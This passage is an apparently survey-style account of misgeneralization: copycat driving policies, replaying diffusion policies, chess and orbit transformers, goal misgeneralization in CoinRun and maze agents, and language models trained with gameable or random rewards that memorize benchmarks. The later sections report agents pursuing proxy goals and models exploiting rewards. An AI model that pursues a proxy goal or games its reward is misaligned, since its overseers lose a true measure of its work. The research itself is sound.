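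### Driving: repeating the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to rely on the road and drives better. A policy is causally confused when it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

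Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a common failure called the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording of a car at a traffic light has 100 frames. The driver brakes in the first 60, while the light is red, and accelerates in the other 40. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 98 of the 99 frames that have a previous action, and wrong only when the light turns green. If this policy controls the car while it is stopped at the light, it keeps repeating its own braking, so the car never starts.

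This explains how more information can lower the loss and make the driving worse. A single image usually does not reveal the driver's previous action, but two successive images do, because they show whether the car has moved. They also contain useful information, such as the speed of other cars. A network that also used the traffic light could predict all 99 actions, so the copycat policy does not fully minimize the loss. But repeating the previous action removes most of the loss, and learning about the light would improve only one prediction in 99. Held-out recordings do not expose the problem, because the expert's previous action predicts the next one equally well there.

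De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
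| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with past positions predicted the demonstrations better and drove worse, although the margins of error for interventions and collisions overlap. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately. In the video game Pong, they added a symbol for the previous action to every image. A network trained on these images had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than one trained on the original images, but it scored fewer points when it played. Across several games and control tasks, networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks that didn't, or never did as well.

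Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated control tasks, in which the imitators received two successive observations. They measured how accurately a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task. The error in predicting the imitator's actions was less than a third of the error for the expert's in a task with a running cheetah, and about a fortieth in one with a humanoid body. Imitators whose actions were especially predictable compared with the expert's tended to earn less reward. Some of the simulated cheetahs never started to move.

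*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some researchers attribute these failures to covariate shift instead, in which an imitator's small errors lead it into situations absent from the recordings, where it makes larger errors. The two explanations overlap, because a misleading cue does no harm until the situation changes. But covariate shift alone does not explain the Pong result, because both networks had to deal with the consequences of their own actions and the one with the extra cue did worse.

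The problem remains unsolved. One general remedy is to let the imitator act and have an expert label the situations it reaches, but this is expensive. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes other remedies as specific to one form of the problem and not shown to work on others. It also mentions robot policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Agents trained by reward can also rely on misleading cues.

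### Robots: replaying a demonstration

A diffusion policy controls a robot by generating a short sequence of movements from noise, guided by the current camera images. Developers typically train such a policy, which has more than 100 million weights, on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They continue until the training loss is low and the test loss is high, which normally indicates overfitting, yet the robots perform well. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these policies act as lookup tables, in effect finding the training image most similar to a new one and replaying the movements that went with it.

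Almost every camera image in the training data is unique, so it is paired with only one recorded sequence of movements, and a policy that minimizes the loss exactly returns that sequence. For new images, the policy could either replay a recorded sequence or blend several into a new one.

To find out which it does, the researchers trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, with one demonstration for each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions. They gave no demonstrations in a square in the middle of the workspace. They then placed the cup between the training positions, moved it through the empty square and out of the fixed camera's view, and added distracting objects and pictures of a cat and a dog.

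They scored each movement as 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* is its average distance from the nearest demonstrated path and *b* is the distance between that path and the second-nearest one. If *a* is 1 centimeter and *b* is 10, the score is 0.9. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two paths scores 0.5.

The scores were close to 1 when the cup was in its training positions, and they stayed there when the researchers added distractors. When the cup stood between training positions, the robot followed a path that closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations. Even when given a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced a sequence very similar to a demonstrated one. For unfamiliar images, it tended to produce the same one or two sequences.

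Replaying demonstrations can still be useful, because the robot takes new images after each short sequence and can then switch to a different one. To test whether replay is enough, He and colleagues built an explicit lookup table. An encoder turns the camera images and the robot's pose into a short code, and a program returns the movements stored with the nearest training code. On relatively small datasets, the table performed as well as the diffusion policy, with 0.34% of the computing time and 0.85% of the memory. This shows that a lookup table is sufficient for such tasks, but the evidence that diffusion policies work like one comes from the similarity scores, which measure whether a movement repeats a demonstration, regardless of whether it succeeds.

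The cup experiment covers a single task with very little data, and the result may not hold for robots trained on much more. In a simpler test, the researchers trained a network with about 9.5 million weights to generate points on the outline of a star. It returned approximately its training points when it had only 20 of them, but reproduced the whole outline when it had 100,000. They expect that diffusion policies, like image generators, may change in the same way as their datasets grow.

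Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, found that other diffusion models of motion can generate paths that each look plausible but as a group have the wrong distribution of some quantity, such as distance traveled or energy. They trace this to small errors along the paths. These models do not simply replay their training paths in the recorded proportions, since that would have preserved the distribution.

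### Chess: outplaying the recorded players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network that imitates weak chess players can become stronger than they are. Using a database of about a billion games from the website Lichess, the researchers trained three transformers, each with 50 million weights, only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks learned to predict the next character of a written game record and received no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

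The result depended on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a program picks moves with the probabilities the network assigns, while near zero it almost always picks the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the rating of the best players in its training data.

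An example with three players shows how this can happen. Each player makes a mistake in a different one of three positions and finds the best move in the other two. A network that predicts their moves as well as possible gives the best move a probability of two-thirds in every position. At a temperature of 1, it also plays two-thirds of the positions correctly on average. At a temperature near zero, it plays all three correctly, because the best move always has a majority.

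This fails when players share a mistake. If two of the three choose the same wrong move and the third chooses the best one, the network gives the wrong move a probability of two-thirds and plays it every time at low temperature. Low temperature then makes the network worse, since at a temperature of 1 it would play the best move a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model needs a low temperature to outscore the best player it was trained on. Suppose every player is equally likely to have supplied the recorded move in any position. A model that exactly minimizes the training loss then gives each move the average of the probabilities the players give it. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. The proof doesn't apply if different players supply the moves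 in different kinds of positions.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. These results fit the idea that averaging removes occasional blunders.

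Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its training games were less diverse. In common positions, the recorded moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits. This evidence covers only three datasets, and the common positions are mostly in the opening and the endgame. It also measures how much the moves vary, while the explanation requires players to make different mistakes.

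Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so a lookup table could not find a majority move for them. The networks must have generalized across similar positions to play well there. Removing errors is enough to explain the higher ratings, so Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the networks can find ideas that human experts could not.

### Orbits: accurate positions and wrong forces

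A short law generates the recorded behavior of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position from the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts every planet will stay where it is.

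To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues studied how it adapted to new tasks, using a test they call an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities form a state that determines how they move next. The researchers created 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 orbit sequences with values computed from the state by a simple formula, and trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset. They then compared the copies' predictions for new sequences. A learner that relies on the state should give similar values to sequences with similar states. The network often gave them different values, and gave similar values to sequences with very different states.

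They then trained the network to predict gravitational force. By Newton's law, its strength is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. When they supplied 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on force strengths from about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, one of which, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), does not depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

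Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same trained network, and a formula search can give unstable results when the numbers are inaccurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the force predictions were wrong than that the network used five separate laws.

The researchers had supplied two true forces for each test system, which is enough to work out the product of the masses. This addresses another possible objection, that the network had no way to determine the masses because a light planet's mass hardly affects its path. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search again found a wrong formula.

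### Objections to the orbit test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test destroys what it is meant to measure. Training on forces changes all the network's weights, so poor predictions afterward do not prove that it had no information about forces before. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout, a weighted sum of its internal values, to predict the force. On 50 test sets from outside the training conditions, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.05 after they retrained the whole network, and 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw positions.

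They also found that retraining had weakened the network's internal information about speed and distance. They attribute this to the retraining data, in which the star always had the same mass. But the formula they recovered from the unchanged network only approximated Newton's law, with an inverse-square term and a remainder.

The low score for raw positions shows that the force is easier to read from the orbit network's internal values, but not that the network uses the force to predict positions. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that even among networks with random weights, four of six exceeded a threshold from earlier readout tests. The result from Internò and colleagues weakens the claim that the orbit network contains no information about forces, but does not refute the finding that it fails to apply this information when it learns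 a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighboring intervals are no more alike than tokens for distant ones, and the trained network had learned their order only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors.

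What these networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, a linear readout recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. The networks with more past positions also made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Ellipses correctly describe these orbits, as Johannes Kepler discovered before Newton explained them. A network can therefore learn a general rule for the positions other than the law its designers were looking for, and that rule may even give a lower training loss.

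In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the force predictions by changing the inputs and the training. They pretrained each network on 100,000 simulated orbits, then retrained the whole network on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. An ordinary network trained to predict the next position scored 0.337. A network that received positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its own internal values would change, scored 0.544. These figures come from a single pretraining run, and they are open to Internò and colleagues' objection because the whole network was retrained.

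Training the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, also improved its forecasts of positions. Over five runs, the average squared error fell from 0.86 to 0.14. The force predictions did not consistently improve, so better position forecasts are not a reliable sign that a network has learned about forces.

### Shortcuts that are neither copies nor the rule

The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues accurately predicted orbits in new solar systems, so it cannot have been copying stored ones. But it did not behave as if it had learned Newton's law either. The researchers suggest that such networks learn task-specific shortcuts, which work for the training task but not for other tasks governed by the same rule. The copycat driver is a simpler case. It predicts new recordings well without needing to store any particular journey, but it has not learned when to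 drive.

Vafa and colleagues found more direct evidence of a shortcut in the board game Othello, in which two players place disks on a board. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, and the networks' top choices were nearly always legal. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, some reconstructions had disks of the wrong color but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks also treated two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. They seemed to keep enough information to choose a legal next move, which is all the loss measures at each step.

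These shortcuts can still include much of the underlying structure. A transformer trained to predict moves and then to tell which player had more disks reached 95.6% accuracy on the second task, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Having more disks doesn't directly affect which moves are legal, so the network had learned more about the board from predicting moves than just which moves were legal.

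## Game and maze agents that learn a different goal from the one rewarded

Unlike the copycat driver, an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from the consequences of its own actions, but it can still fail in situations that training did not contain. Some agents have only memorized how to get through their training levels, while others handle new levels skillfully but head for the wrong thing.

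### Memorized levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to measure the first problem. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like and keep some out of training. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each. The table shows the share of levels that the better of two architectures completed.

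| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of the new ones, while those trained on 16,000 did almost as well on new levels as on their training levels. The number of levels an agent needs depends on the task. In random mazes where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings, the success rate on new mazes was still about 12 percentage points lower than on training mazes after training on 16,000, and the gap closed only at about 128,000.

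*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, called Procgen, in which agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the agents' scores on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers suggest that the levels act as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

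They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

### Running past the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when it trains on many levels. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that goes for the coin and one that goes right earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), many more than the agents needed to handle new levels. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored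 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

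In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a more direct control by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so the agent must have been hitting the visible coins by accident too. In Langosco and colleagues' comparison, the agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

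When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it much less often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that when the coin was always at the end of the level, an agent still learned to run to the end, even with almost 100 million levels to draw on. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins in any position. To learn to get the coin, an agent therefore needs levels in which the coin's position varies, and a large number of levels does not ensure that.

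### Two proxies in one agent

Each CoinRun agent consists of two networks built on shared image-processing layers. The policy, or actor, picks the actions. The value estimator, or critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation, and training reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Langosco and colleagues found that neither network had learned to respond to the coin as intended, and that each had learned a different substitute for it.

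The critic evaluated 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. During training, the coin was always next to a wall, and an analysis of which pixels influenced the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. The agent went through the wall and continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas a policy that had learned to seek what the critic rated highly should have made it stop there or come back. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. An agent might therefore pursue the wrong goal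 even if its critic had learned the right one.

### Proxies that fit training imperfectly

Agents can also learn a proxy that sometimes fails during training, unlike "go right", which earned as much reward as "get the coin" on every training level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, so going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. As the region grew, the agents found randomly placed cheese more often, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

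In another maze game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes they tried to reach the pictures of collected keys at the edge of the screen. One likely reason is that agents encountered keys more often than rewards in training, so keys were easier to learn from.

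### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

An agent that gets stuck in a corner also earns no reward, so researchers need a way to tell incompetence from the competent pursuit of something else. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that it came from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other is that it came from a device *d*, a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action. They compute the probability of the path under each explanation, averaged over the possible reward functions or devices:

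p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) η(*R*), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | *d*) η(*d*),

where η is the probability given to each reward function or device in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low in the new situation and p_agent is on average larger than p_device.

The researchers tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. Paths that led directly to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and sensible values of η are hard to choose, so for games like CoinRun they inferred the goal from how the agent behaved.

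Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They state that the network need not represent a goal internally or want to achieve it. Under either definition, "the agent's goal is to go right" describes the agent's behavior.

### Following a partner into penalties

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since an agent could earn it only by reaching the coin, but Langosco and colleagues chose training levels where pursuing a proxy would also earn it. Shah and colleagues describe a case that nobody designed to make a proxy work. It involved an existing agent that had learned to imitate others in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner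 that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the order after the partner disappeared.

The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated the obstacles as well as before, but it kept following the partner, incurred repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent that acted at random. Its input included its recent rewards, so it had enough information to detect that the partner was wrong. But its partners in training had always been right, so it had never had to learn when to stop following one. The agent had also trained on a separate loss for predicting its partner's position, which may have encouraged it to rely on the partner.

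Shah and colleagues, who also give examples from language models, point out that researchers designed many of the known cases to show goal misgeneralization. These cases prove that it can happen when the reward is correct, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is.

### Agents that choose between colored shapes

When several goals fit the training levels, predicting which one an agent will learn would be useful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by color instead of shape.

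*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such choices systematically. The researchers trained agents in small mazes, each containing one object. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object was red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, so there were 12 possible goals, and one agent was trained on each. The researchers then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. These 96 copies brought the total in the main analysis to 108 agents.

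Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. They used 24 objects, including some with a color or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. The 108 agents had never seen two objects at once in training, so the reward had not determined how they would choose.

Their choices were still fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is A's score minus B's. If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions matched the more frequent choice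 in an average of 89.73% of cases. This average also includes 190 agents from further experiments, in which training mazes could contain a second object that earned no reward.

These scores summarize an agent's behavior but do not show that its network stores a value for each object. An agent that went to whichever object looked most like its training goal could choose just as consistently.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the result depended on the combination of shape and color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

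Early goals also persisted through later training. After training first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed little preference for the new one. For example, when an agent was trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. One likely reason is that an agent that already goes to red objects earns the new reward from the start and has little left to learn.

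### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's latent policy gradients model predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training goals alone. It gives each object the value *v* = φ · *Sw*, where φ marks the object's color and shape, *w* is a list of ten numbers that change during simulated training, and *S* is a fixed table. The table sets how quickly training affects each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. The predicted probability that an agent reaches a single object is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

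The model simulates each stage of training by gradient ascent, changing *w* to raise this probability for the current goal. An added term keeps the probability from approaching 1, so with enough steps the goal's value settles at a fixed target. The goal's features that training affects more quickly receive a larger share of the increase. Training on a goal whose value is already near the target changes *w* little.

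Suppose the target is 3, all values start at zero, training changes the value of crosses twice as fast as the value of red or diamonds, and features do not affect one another. Training on a red cross then adds 1 to the value of red and 2 to the value of crosses. If the agent instead trains on a red diamond first, red and diamonds each gain 1.5. A red cross then already has a value of 1.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only the remaining 1.5, with 0.5 going to red and 1 to crosses.

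| Training goals | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The example reproduces the observed effects. The value of diamonds persists through the second stage, the value of red increases, and crosses gain less value than they would have without the earlier training. The order of the goals also matters. In the second row, the agent would choose a red diamond (value 3.5) slightly more often than the red cross it had trained on last.

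Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and compared the model with simpler versions. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the observed ones. The table shows the error for training histories left out of the fitting, and for two-stage agents when they fitted the model only to agents with one goal.

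| Model | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Including the earlier goal clearly improves the predictions, but knowing which goal came first adds little. Either the order of the goals has only a small effect on most choices, or the model captures that effect poorly. In 87.7% of cases, excluding near-ties, the full model correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting whether an agent will go to an object at all.

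The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Fitting those feature values directly to each agent's choices would still leave an error of about 0.125, so the model is fairly close to the best that this assumption allows. The model might not suit goals that can't be divided into such simple parts. Brown and Young tested only one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two goals in sequence.

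Langosco and colleagues also trained each agent only once, which could matter because chance affects what an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the same maze. They found that agents preferred color because they detected the goal through one of the image's color channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the random numbers used in training, could have different preferences, and a few behaved very differently from the rest.

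Brown and Young's model predicts most choices without any information about the seed, so chance cannot have dominated in their mazes. But their finding that shape outweighs color may not hold elsewhere, since Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with a yellow line. Learning a particular agent's goal would still require testing that agent.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Another approach is to find the training levels in which the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training can fail even when it includes some of these levels. Suppose that finding the cheese earns 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in only one level in 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner earns an average of at least 0.999, so training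 that stops once the average is within 0.001 of the best possible could produce this agent.

They instead propose training on regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. In minimax regret training, a second program called the adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores cheese away from the corner, its regret in levels with cheese elsewhere can be as high as 1, so the adversary repeatedly selects those levels, even if they were rare at first. The designers do not need to know which proxy the agent has learned.

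Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works with an ideal adversary, but only for levels that the adversary could have chosen. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret in every level. So if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its regret is at most ε in every level, and its reward is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels.

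In practice, the adversary has to find these levels and estimate the regret. The researchers compared ordinary training with several regret-based methods in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones to produce the intended behavior. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a second world, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%. The strongest method worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%, but it used the exact maximum reward possible on each level, which is normally unknown.

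Without that information, the methods estimated the best possible reward from the highest score any version of the agent had achieved in the level. This estimate failed in the third world, a version of the game with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so agents rarely got a high score there by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret and neglected these levels, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

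The approach also requires the reward to be correct in the distinguishing levels, where designers may not have thought about what they want. The adversary must also be able to reach such levels. When the original training set contained none, the method could succeed only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using rewards from levels that distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end. Their company's proprietary algorithm analyzed images from 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins and produced two possible reward functions, one for each goal. A person could then identify the correct one by comparing two pictures. After further training with the chosen function, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of new levels, up from 59.13%. This method also depends on finding levels where the two goals require different behavior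 before the agent's choice between them matters.

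## Language models trained with rewards that can be gamed

A language model has already been trained to predict text when reinforcement learning begins, whereas agents in games and mazes usually start from random weights. The effect of a reward therefore depends partly on what the model already tends to write. For mathematics and programming tasks, many developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives it 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.

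GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models with rewards, has the model write several answers to each question. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the question gives no signal about which to favor.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the improvement from such training comes from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with several different rewards. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the gain after 300 training steps.

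| What earned 1 point | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token that started at 1% rises above 1.2%, high scores no longer raise its probability, but low scores still lower it. A token that started at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping never stops high scores from raising its probability. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model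 already does often.

One such habit was writing Python code as part of the solution, although the model could not run it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. At those rates, a model that always wrote code would score about 61%. The model trained with random rewards reached about 71%, so the shift toward code can explain only part of the gain.

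The same rewards often failed with other models. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

### Whether the model had memorized the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model's training data had included the test problems. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly.

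This is strong evidence that the model had memorized much of the test, but it does not show how random rewards raised the score. They might have helped the model retrieve memorized answers or brought out a general ability to reason. Either would raise the score on MATH-500, but only the second should also help with new problems.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Shao and colleagues' original experiments also suggest that memorization contributed to the gains from random rewards. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's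 training data ended, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough.

The results on new problems favor memorization as the main explanation for the MATH-500 gain, but they do not rule out other explanations. Long calculations may require different habits from competition problems. Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen model scored much lower when questions were in its official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored its score without that format.

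*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It cites work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the bias from clipping too small to explain them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its probabilities. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The paper proposes that random rewards can help if the model can already produce the useful behavior. On all these accounts, the gain comes from something already in the model, since random rewards carry no information about which answers are better.

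### When the correct answer is always A

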